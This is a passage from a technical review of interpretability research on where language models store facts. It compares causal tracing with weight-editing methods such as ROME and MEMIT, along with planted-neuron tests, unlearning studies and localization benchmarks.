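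Hase and colleagues found a similar conflict in GPT-J. An edit that moves an island to another country might also make the model describe the island as a university campus. To detect such side effects, they had the original model describe each subject, then measured how much less likely those descriptions became after the edit. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, while editing earlier layers did better on most of the others. Including this measure in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and shifted the best layers to edit slightly towards the middle.

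A trace gives only one ranking of the layers, so it can't match the rankings from every measure of editing. If it matched only rewrite accuracy, that would be weak evidence that the fact is stored at the peak, because another reasonable measure would give a different best layer.

Researchers choose edit layers in different ways. Kwon and colleagues still use causal tracing, and edit the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) instead searched for the best layer of Llama 3 directly and edited layer 1. The two approaches point to fairly close layers in this family of models, since Kwon and colleagues' traces of Llama 3.1 8B peaked at layer 4.

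With some editing methods, the choice of layers hardly matters. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 with a trained network that computes the weight changes. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0% when the method chose layers separately for each input. On the paper's main measure of generalization, tracing scored 93.3%, the last three layers 93.1%, and choosing layers for each input 91.1%. Tracing had a clearer advantage over the last three layers on a second generalization measure, with 75.0% against 70.9%.

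### Two diffusion models with different results

If tracing and editing disagree only because tracing measures location badly, other localization methods should also disagree with tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested this in LLaDA and Dream, where causal tracing, gradients and MLP knockout all identified the same early-to-middle layers.

The researchers used MEMIT to edit 500 CounterFact facts at once. They edited four adjacent layers at the last subject token, then moved this window through the network one layer at a time. An edit counted as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's generated text. They averaged the localization scores over the same four-layer windows and calculated the rank correlation between the localization and edit-success curves.

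In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing and editing was 0.98. In Dream it was only 0.33, although the results of the three localization methods agreed at least as well there as in LLaDA. So a fault peculiar to causal tracing can't explain the low correlation in Dream. In all three methods' results, the MLP layers' importance declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits worked across a much wider range of layers.

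That wide range is another form of the ceiling problem. A rank correlation uses only the order of the windows, so a difference of one percentage point can count as much as a difference of fifty. When many windows have nearly the same success rate, the results on a few of the 500 facts can change their order. Dream's correlation of 0.33 may partly reflect chance differences between windows that work about equally well. It still shows that a researcher could not have learned from the traces how far the usable range extended.

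The 0.98 in LLaDA should also be read with caution, because adjacent editing windows share three of their four layers. The researchers also traced one set of facts and edited another. Their result supports the assumption on average in LLaDA, but it can't show whether a fact with an unusual trace should be edited at unusual layers.

The two regions overlapped but did not match exactly, so the researchers chose which layers to edit by direct search. They selected layers 4–7 in both diffusion models, layers 1–4 in Llama 3 8B and layers 7–10 in Qwen2.5 7B. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights, but its best window was three layers earlier.

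In a smaller model, DiffuGPT-m, the mismatch between tracing and editing was instead in the token. The traces peaked at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token. This comparison somewhat favours the last token, because the researchers chose the layers by testing edits at that token. Edits at the first token might have worked better in other layers. In LLaDA-1.5 and DiffuLLaMA, both the tracing peak and the most successful edits were at the last subject token.

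## Why edits succeed away from the peak, and what an edit proves

Researchers often test a localization claim by editing the site it points to. If the model's answer changes, they count this as evidence that the site holds the fact. Written out, the argument runs:

1. An edit at this site changes the model's answer.
2. Edits succeed only at sites where the model stores the fact.
3. So the model stores the fact at this site.

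An experiment can establish that an edit changed the model's answer. Concluding that the model stores the fact at the edited layer also requires assuming that edits succeed only where the fact is stored. That assumption is doubtful. If it were true, nearly every layer of GPT-J would store every fact, because Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked at every layer they edited except the last.

A weaker premise would be that edits succeed more often at storage sites than elsewhere. A successful edit would then be some evidence of storage, but its strength would depend on how often edits succeed at other sites. Suppose edits work 99% of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in one that doesn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, which barely changes them. If edits elsewhere worked only 5% of the time, the factor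 would be about 20. An experiment that edits only the suspected site can't distinguish these cases, and Hase and colleagues criticise earlier localization studies for leaving out the comparison with other sites.

### What a ROME edit needs

The MLP matrix that ROME changes, *W*, receives a vector of neuron activations, called the key, and outputs a vector, called the value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* gives the update as

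$$\hat W = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here *k*\* is the subject's key, for example the layer's activations at the last subject token, averaged over many texts that mention the subject. The value *v*\* is what the layer should output for that key. The experimenter finds it by using gradient descent to adjust that output until the model gives the new answer. The matrix *C* describes how keys vary across ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share. The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector.

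For any key *k*, the edited matrix outputs

$$\hat W k = Wk + s\,(v_* - Wk_*),\qquad s=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the subject's own key, *s* is 1 and the output is exactly *v*\*. For other subjects, *s* should be close to 0, so their outputs hardly change.

The edit therefore needs a key that distinguishes the subject from others, and a value that the later layers will turn into the new answer. The layer doesn't need to have stored the fact, because its old contents enter the formula only through *Wk*\*, which the update subtracts. The subtraction works equally well whether *Wk*\* encodes the old fact, encodes something irrelevant or is zero.

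An edit may also fail for reasons unrelated to storage. Edits to GPT-J's last layer fail almost completely, probably because no later attention layer can carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* describes a different failure in GPT-2 XL. An edit that moved China to Antarctica raised the model's perplexity fiftyfold, because the denominator in the update differed from its normal range by a factor of about a thousand. Earlier researchers had linked this fault to single-token subjects at the start of the prompt. Similar edits to "Sri Lanka" (several tokens) and to "Germany" in mid-sentence did no such damage, and a corrected version of ROME fixed the China edit.

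### How an empty layer can override a full one

A small example shows how an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose a model has two MLP layers, A and B, that add to the scores of "Seattle", "Paris" and "Rome". Both receive the key (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower. Layer A stores the facts by adding 4 to "Seattle" for the Space Needle and 4 to "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower. Layer B stores nothing, so its matrix is all zeros.

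To move the Space Needle to Rome, the experimenter edits layer B with the value (0, 0, 8). If *C* is the identity matrix, the update is

$$\hat W_B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\\8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores, and the probability of "Rome" among the three cities, are then:

| Prompt and edit | Seattle | Paris | Rome | Probability of "Rome" |
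|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, no edit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Space Needle, layer B edited | 4 | 0 | 8 | 98.2% |
| Space Needle, layer A edited | 0 | 0 | 8 | 99.9% |
| Eiffel Tower, either layer edited | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.8% |

A causal trace of the unedited model would correctly identify layer A, since restoring layer B's output would do nothing. Yet editing B would work almost as well as editing A. The old fact would still be in A, and ablating B afterward would make the model answer "Seattle" again.

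Editing layer B can also erase a fact that the layer never stored. If the layer's new value subtracts 4 from the score for "Seattle", the model no longer favors that city. This may be why Hase and colleagues found that traces hardly predicted whether an edit would succeed, even when the aim was to remove a fact.

The choice of layer still matters in this example. If the Eiffel Tower's key in layer B were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the two towers' keys would overlap. Then *s* would be 0.6, and the edit would also add 4.8 to "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, which is enough to beat "Paris". A layer can be a poor place to edit because its keys overlap, whether or not it stores the fact.

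### Overriding a fact or changing a necessary step

Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation. A model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, and they suggest that editing one layer can override what five or ten others add, whether those layers come before or after it. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They also point out that swapping a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage, because each layer depends on receiving the right kind of input. It would therefore be surprising if a fact could enter the residual stream almost anywhere. The way ROME computes *v*\* may resolve this difficulty. The experimenter optimizes the value separately for each edited layer, by running the model through all the layers above it, so the value already has a form those layers can use.

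*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* offers another explanation. An edit may succeed because it changes a necessary step in processing the subject, even if the weights that store the fact are elsewhere. If so, edits should work worse in layers that the model can skip.

The paper doesn't test this prediction by editing, but one of its patching results suggests that changing the subject's state can change the answer even in layers where the model no longer needs to process the subject. When the researchers replaced the subject's state after the last necessary layer with that of another subject, both models failed on more than 99% of the facts. An edit in those later layers could change the answer in the same way.

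### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a mechanism by which an edit could work in a layer that normally plays no part in recalling the fact. They start from a finer form of activation patching, which replaces an activation only along one direction. If *h* is the original activation, *h′* is the one from the other prompt, and **v** is a vector of length 1, then

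$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (\mathbf v^\top h' - \mathbf v^\top h)\,\mathbf v$$

Their example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, its hidden activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The activation *h*₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call *h*₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. Only *h*₃ both varies with the input and affects the output.

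Now suppose the experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the activations for 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, yet *h*₃ is still 1. The patch changed the output through a dormant pathway, by using a difference in *h*₁ to activate *h*₂, even though it seems to have found where the network represents its input.

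MLP layers have plenty of room for such pathways. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. Activations along some of these disconnected directions will differ between prompts, and a patch can combine one of these directions with a dormant direction.

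Makelov and colleagues found such combinations for facts in GPT-2 XL. They trained a direction for a pair of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, so that patching along it changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. Patching all of the MLP layer's activations, including those along the trained direction, also had a negligible effect. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they found similar directions even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights stores nothing about the task, so this is good evidence that patching along a trained direction can succeed even in a layer that doesn't store the relevant information.

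A rank-one edit resembles a patch along one direction, because both add a fixed vector to the layer's output in an amount set by one direction of the layer's input. For each such patch, the researchers derived a rank-one edit that makes the same change at the patched token. They also looked for a one-direction intervention to imitate each ROME edit. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the imitations were very similar to ROME on every measure the researchers used. When they removed the disconnected part, every imitation's rewrite score fell below 0.001.

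The imitations were closest to ROME in the layers above 17 and 18, the two that researchers usually edit in this model. The results therefore help explain why edits work above the tracing peak, but they are weaker evidence about edits at the peak. The comparison also didn't test whether the edits changed related facts as they should. Makelov and colleagues don't consider it a fault for an edit to work through a dormant pathway, since an edit is supposed to change the model. They think the mistake is to conclude from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact.

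### A dispute about the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the patching effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that representations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later computations, so a direction with a disconnected part reflects how the network works.

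They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because a genuine direction can fail it. In the example network, *h*₃ carries the signal, and patching it from 5 into 1 gives the right output, 5. Removing the disconnected part of this direction reduces the output to 1.8.

That figure depends on whether one rescales the remaining vector to length 1. With rescaling, the patch gives the full 5, but so does the direction that used the dormant pathway, because the network has a single output and what remains of both directions is identical. The example network is therefore too simple for the test to separate the two cases.

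The test separated two directions in GPT-2 small. On the name task, patching a trained direction in the eighth layer's MLP activations reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% without the disconnected part. For a direction in the residual stream after the same layer, the reduction was 140.7% with that part and 127.5% without it. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Wu and colleagues reply that patching the MLP direction flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the 46.7% reduction meaningful because three components with the same effect would change the answer.

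Wu and colleagues also object to the experiment on facts because each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts. The direction may therefore only return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. This is a fair objection to treating such a direction as the model's representation of a landmark's location. But it also weakens the argument that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. ROME fits each edit to a single fact too, so by the same reasoning its success may not show anything more general about the model.

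### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The three explanations of the mismatch predict different things:

| Explanation | Where edits should work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding (Hase and colleagues) | Many layers, whether or not they store the fact | Edits work only in layers that store the fact |
| Necessary step (Hochman and colleagues) | Layers that the subject must pass through | Edits work equally well in layers that the model can skip |
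| Dormant pathway (Makelov and colleagues) | MLP layers between the components that supply and use the information | Edits still work without the disconnected part |

The overriding and dormant-pathway explanations are compatible, since a layer could override others through a dormant pathway. ROME works across a wide range of layers, which supports both explanations and is harder to explain if an edit must change a necessary step. However, the evidence for that range comes mostly from older models, while Hochman and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. To test this directly, researchers could find the layers necessary for each fact in one of these models, then compare edits there with edits in layers the model can skip.

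A case in *KnowledgeDebugger* suggests that a model processes an edited fact differently from an original one. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". In the logit lens, the first related token, "Cape", entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" reached first place at layer 42. After the researchers used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" reached first place as early as layer 24.

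The new birthplace appears at an earlier layer than the old one did. If the edit had simply replaced the old birthplace in the model's memory, one might expect both to appear at about the same depth, and the paper concludes that the model processes the injected fact differently. But the test covers only one fact, and an unusually strong signal could also appear early even if it came from the original storage site. The edit was made at layer 17, whereas a causal trace would have pointed to layer 7. Editing layer 7 gave similar results, so the early appearance seems to come from the way ROME writes a fact.

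### Edits at randomly chosen sites

An edit that supports a localization claim should work better at the proposed site than at random ones. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran this comparison for truthfulness in the 2023 model Alpaca-7B. They started with an existing method that makes the model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method selects the heads where a probe best distinguishes true answers from false ones.

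With the method's own vectors, the selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads. This is weaker evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness than it seems, because the method computes its vectors from the same activations that the probes use. A head where the probe does badly may therefore also receive a noisy vector, and the random heads might have failed only because their edits were poor.

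Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, adjusting it to make the true answers in true-false pairs more likely. They scored the model's own answers by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, since a model could otherwise avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. The trained edit at the selected heads did about as well as an edit trained the same way on the attention heads in every layer, and the trained edit at the random heads often did just as well.

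They then trained edits for 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these edits were as effective as training across the whole model, and none of those heads had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model would work equally well alone. Location still made some difference, because most single heads did worse. But a successful edit at one head couldn't show that truthfulness was located there, because edits at many other heads would have succeeded too.

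The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of answers that the experimenter supplies. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect the model's knowledge, even if they have no special control over the text it generates. The study shows that a comparison with random sites can mislead if the edits at those sites are weak. It covers only attention heads and a broad behaviour, so it doesn't show that random MLP layers would be equally good for editing a single fact.

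### Grammar, synonyms and reversals

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether the edited sites contain knowledge at all. They took the original gradient-based method for finding knowledge neurons and applied it to grammar. Their main example was the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words.

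Using this method, Niu and colleagues found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared for every tested combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. When they set it to zero, the probabilities of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", also fell. So did the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with plurals. They infer that the neuron responds partly to which words tend to occur together, instead of following a rule of grammar.

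The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the neurons for facts, and the method located both about equally sharply. Yet suppressing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. Finding a concentrated set of neurons therefore doesn't show that they determine the answer, or that what they store is a fact. MLP layers may still store both facts and grammatical patterns. Niu and colleagues prefer to say that these layers store "token expression patterns", and consider it an oversimplification at best to say that they store knowledge.

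They also tested ROME edits on synonyms and reversals. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model recommended a lawyer for a "toothache", but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". After another edit, it named Rome as the capital of Canada, but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the edits succeeded on the original prompts at least 96% of the time, but much less often on synonyms and reversals.

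The rank-one formula explains why this can happen. The edit adds a response to one subject's key, without changing everything the model associates with dentists or capitals. If the edit was made for "toothache" and "tooth pain" produces a sufficiently different key, *s* is close to 0 and the output hardly changes. Similarly, the reversed prompt contains "Rome" but doesn't produce the key for "Canada".

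The failure on synonyms is stronger evidence of this than the failure on reversals. A model may learn each direction of a fact separately, and then even a perfect edit to one direction would leave the other unchanged. The Canada edit also doesn't make "Rome is the capital of Italy" false, so "Italy" is still a reasonable answer.

### Editing by entity and by relation

Most editing experiments change a fact through its subject. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, also changed facts through the relation, such as "is the capital of". They reasoned that if a model stores each fact as a unit, it shouldn't matter which part of the fact the edit uses. They then tested the edits from both perspectives. For ROME, the success rates were:

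| Edit made through | Model | Tested through the entity | Tested through the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | GPT-2 XL | 27.9% | 99.99% |
| Relation | GPT-J | 31.0% | 100% |
| Entity | GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| Entity | GPT-J | 99.99% | 91.4% |

Edits made through the relation almost always succeeded when tested through the relation, but usually failed when tested through the entity. Edits made through the entity carried over to the other test much better, though less well when the prompts were rephrased. In GPT-2 XL, these edits succeeded on 96.6% of rephrased prompts when tested through the entity and 74.5% when tested through the relation.

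Wei and colleagues conclude that models represent entities and relations separately. They also ran causal traces on 1,207 statements, adding noise to the relation instead of the subject, and found a larger role for attention and higher MLP layers than in traces of the subject. But the asymmetry between the edits may not come from separate storage. The effect of a rank-one update depends on the key the experimenter chooses, so edits made with different keys can have different consequences even if the original fact has only one location. If a successful edit showed where a fact is stored, a nearly perfect score on its own test would make each edit equally good evidence of the location, but the results on the other test show that such a score reveals little.

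### Whether the mismatch counts against tracing

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing looks for where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, while editing tests where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. In the example with layers A and B, the trace is therefore correct to identify layer A even though the edit succeeds in layer B.

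This defence also removes some of the evidence for tracing. Meng and colleagues took successful edits near the peak as confirmation of the trace, but such edits are little evidence for it if successful edits far from the peak are no evidence against it. Hase and colleagues accept that if the two methods answer different questions, editing experiments add no further evidence for localization claims.

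The defence also works only for the claim that a traced site carries information about the fact, not for the claim that the weights there store it. Wang and Veitch ask researchers to state which claim they mean. If "localized here" means only that an edit here can change the behaviour, a successful edit proves it by definition. But monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires those heads to be at least necessary for it, which a successful edit doesn't establish.

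Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the causal traces but reject their broader conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not help to change its behaviour. They point out that ROME changes only the MLP layers, although attention also had a role in the original traces. They think better control will require explaining the whole process.

Tracing and editing both indicate that the last subject token is important, a finding that Hase and colleagues count among the useful results of tracing. But this agreement could have a simpler explanation than the fact being stored there. In "Space Needle", attention can combine both words only at the end of the name, so the last token is the earliest position where a key can distinguish this landmark from other things called "Space". An edit needs such a key regardless of where the model stores the fact, and a trace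 is likely to show a large effect at the last token for the same reason.

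## Tests in which the location is known in advance

When edit success doesn't match causal tracing results, either tracing identified the wrong layers, or it identified the right ones and edits also work elsewhere. With natural facts, researchers can't tell which explanation is correct, because nobody knows which weights changed when GPT-J learned where the Space Needle is. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking one localization method against another is circular, because it measures only whether the methods agree.

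To check whether an experiment finds the right location, researchers can teach a model something new while allowing only chosen weights to change. They can also build a model with a separate memory, so that they know roughly where its facts must be.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They worked with GPT-2 and Pythia models, which had been trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, randomly picked a small share of its MLP neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence.

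A localization method then had to find the chosen neurons. Its score was the share of them that it found:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{planted neurons that the method found}}{\text{all planted neurons}}$$

Chang and colleagues compared five methods. Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and measures the damage. Integrated gradients is the gradient-based method used to find knowledge neurons. Activations selects neurons that are strongly active and have large output weights. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from research on shrinking networks. They adjust a mask over all the neurons at once to learn which ones to keep.

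All five methods did far better than chance, and the two mask methods did best. The researchers planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and used each method to select 0.5%. Hard Concrete found over 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models, while random selection would find 0.5%. But each method selected five times as many neurons as were planted, so at 80% recall only about 16% of the selected neurons were correct.

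The five methods did not include causal tracing. Zero-Out is the closest to the ablations described earlier, and it did worse than the mask methods even though it measures each neuron's effect directly. Chang and colleagues think the mask methods did better because they evaluate many neurons together. This fits the evidence that effects measured separately are a poor guide to the combined effect.

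### Deleting text that a model had already memorized

The second test used passages that the models had memorized in pretraining, such as famous quotations and mailing addresses. No answer key exists for these, so Chang and colleagues set the neurons that each method found to zero. They then measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly, and repeated the measurement on the other memorized passages. These are the losses in GPT-2 XL when they removed 0.5% of the neurons:

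| Method | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Slimming | 57.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Activations | 29.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Random neurons | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The neurons clearly mattered more for the target than for other passages. But the averages in the last column include some large losses. Removing the neurons found for one address also badly damaged recall of other addresses, and similar damage occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. In Pythia 6.9B, the average loss on other passages reached 14.7 points with Hard Concrete.

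Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods failed to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. They found web pages that quote several of the literary works together, which could have led the model to learn them jointly. If it did, no method could find a set of neurons that belongs to one passage alone.

The researchers also found that removing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers damaged the target passage much more than removing the same number from a single layer. The only exception was layer 1, where removing neurons also heavily damaged the other passages. So the memorized text doesn't seem to depend on one layer, although reciting a passage word for word may work differently from recalling a fact in any wording.

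### Unlearning in the right region

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular information while keeping the rest. If information is in known weights, changing only those weights should remove it with the least damage. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The information to forget was a set of questions and answers about roughly 400 of the 4,000 entries in a dataset on fictitious authors.

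In one test, researchers first trained each model on the entries it should keep. They then picked 10% of the MLP neurons at random and taught the model the remaining entries by changing only those neurons' output weights. From this point, they ran the same unlearning method twice, once restricted to the same neurons and once to another random 10%.

Forgetting more usually means retaining less, so Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the unlearning and measured the area under the resulting curve of retention against forgetting. A higher score is better:

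| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1, planted region | Llama 3.1, other region | OLMo 2, planted region | OLMo 2, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right region made no clear difference. The planted region did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, including those on a second measure of the same trade-off, which is about what chance would give. All the p-values were above 0.3. Five random seeds per comparison are too few to rule out a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

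This might have happened because unlearning methods train on the model's final output, which many different changes can produce. The researchers therefore trained Llama to reproduce the MLP outputs that every layer had produced before the model learned the planted information. Changing the other region achieved this about as well as changing the region where the information was planted.

When edits to natural facts worked no better at traced layers than elsewhere, the traces might have been wrong. That can't explain this result, because the researchers knew the location and it still didn't help. The result supports the explanation that one set of weights can override another, and supports it more strongly than the comparisons with random attention heads, in which the true location was unknown.

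The result doesn't show that all layers are equally good places to edit, though. Lee and colleagues scattered both regions across the whole network, so they compared different neurons in much the same layers. They also acknowledge that the result may not hold for models trained in the ordinary way, which updates all the weights.

### Whether deleted information comes back

Unlearning can hide information without removing it, so a little further training may bring it back. LACUNA tests whether this happens. Boglioni and colleagues trained models with one billion and seven billion weights on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only a separate 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually at random. They mixed in ordinary text, which could change all the weights.

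They then tried three existing unlearning methods and measured how well the changes matched the planted weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight changed more than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. An unlearning method given the true location scored 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could change only the planted weights.

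Afterwards, the researchers trained the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times for each deleted address. The version with the true location leaked the fewest addresses. But the best existing method resisted this attack equally well for numerical details such as phone numbers.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise unlearning erases information more durably. This could be compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, which concerned forgetting and retention without a later attempt to recover the information. But LACUNA's comparison isolates the effect of location less well than Lee and colleagues' does, because the version given the location also used a different training objective from the other methods. Lee and colleagues changed only the region.

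The two studies also differ in what else the planted weights held. LACUNA stored information about the people to forget and the people to remember in separate weights. Lee and colleagues first trained all the weights on the information to keep, so even changes in the right region could damage it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the idea that such overlap matters. Models whose knowledge was less entangled lost less of what they were supposed to keep, with the data and unlearning algorithms held fixed.

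Location may therefore matter more for some goals than for others. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) report that the results of unlearning and editing differed starkly depending on how they chose the components to change. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position, treating evidence about location as one input when choosing which weights to change.

### A model with a built-in memory

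A localization experiment should at least succeed when a model has a separate place for facts. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, built such a model and trained it on invented facts linking one entity to another. The model passes its input through the same three transformer layers four times. After each of the first three passes, it reads from a memory of 128 small networks, called experts. A router selects which experts to use.

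For each fact, one expert received 93% to 98% of the routing weight. Suppressing it at every read gave a clear result, averaged over five training runs:

| Intervention | Facts recalled correctly |
|---|---|
| Suppress the fact's main expert | 16.9% |
| Suppress wrong experts | 100.0% |
| Suppress random sites | 98.8% |

This test is a useful positive control because it shows that an intervention can identify a storage site when a model has one. The average covers a wide range, from 2% to 46% depending on the training run. When Niu suppressed the main expert only at the first read, the model still recalled between 38% and 94% of facts, because it could read the same expert again later. An experimenter who tested only the first read might have concluded that the expert hardly mattered.

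When Niu set the memory's output to zero, the model still recalled 33% of the facts, so some of them must also have been in the transformer layers. When Niu instead disabled the experts but left the router in place, recall fell to 2%. Even for a known memory, then, the measured dependence varied with the kind of ablation.

The model also allows a better test of edits than checking whether the edited answer changes. Niu changed single facts and then asked questions that required two steps, like asking where someone's spouse was born after changing who the spouse is. In two designs with a memory, 71% to 96% of the two-step answers changed to match the edit. In a standard transformer without a memory, at most 3% did, although every direct edit had succeeded. A successful direct edit therefore didn't show whether a model had a reusable store.

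Niu does not claim that the results extend to models trained on natural language. The control is also much easier than tracing a fact in GPT-J, because the router's weights already show which expert to test.

### Comparing a model before and after an edit

Editing an ordinary model also gives researchers a known location to test against, because they know exactly which weights they changed. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT to change facts in Gemma 2 2B and compared attribution graphs from before and after the edits. An attribution graph approximates the MLP layers with a large set of features, many of which respond to recognisable topics. It estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

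In one example, MEMIT edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10, which are within the range MEMIT edited, and others appeared at the end of the prompt in late layers. Features associated with Paris disappeared mainly at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25.

The edit had not altered the weights in those later layers. Their activity changed because they received different input, so they carried the new fact without storing it.

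Finding the edited layers was also easier than finding a particular fact. One feature at the subject, within the edited layers, reappeared in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, and Friedman and Song think it probably reflects editing itself. Across 500 edits, about 94% of the features in the new graphs counted as having appeared. Counting only changes larger than nearly all of those on unrelated prompts reduced that share to 14%.

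To test whether the selected features mattered, the researchers amplified the new ones in the unedited model. Without the filter, the top 5% raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average over all words. The same number of features, chosen only for their influence on the new answer in the edited model's graph, raised it by 5.90. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well without the filter, and the simpler one did better with it. Comparing the graphs was therefore more useful for finding what the edit had added than for finding where the old fact had been.

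The edit also made the approximation less accurate on the edited prompts, so some changes in the graphs may not correspond to changes in the model.

### Rankings on shared tasks

Most localization papers choose their own tasks and measures, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets shared tasks and measures. Its circuit section covers the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, in GPT-2 small and three newer models. That section doesn't include completing facts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

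Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps different shares of the top-ranked connections, ablates the rest, and calculates faithfulness, *f*, which is 0 if the circuit performs like a fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the intact one. One of its two main scores is the average distance from a perfect match over all circuit sizes *k*:

$$\text{distance}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

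Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods were attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, and methods that learn a mask. They also trained a model to perform the name task with a known circuit, so they could score methods against that circuit.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results for both kinds of test. For the known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The other columns give the distance on the name task:

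| Attribution patching method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
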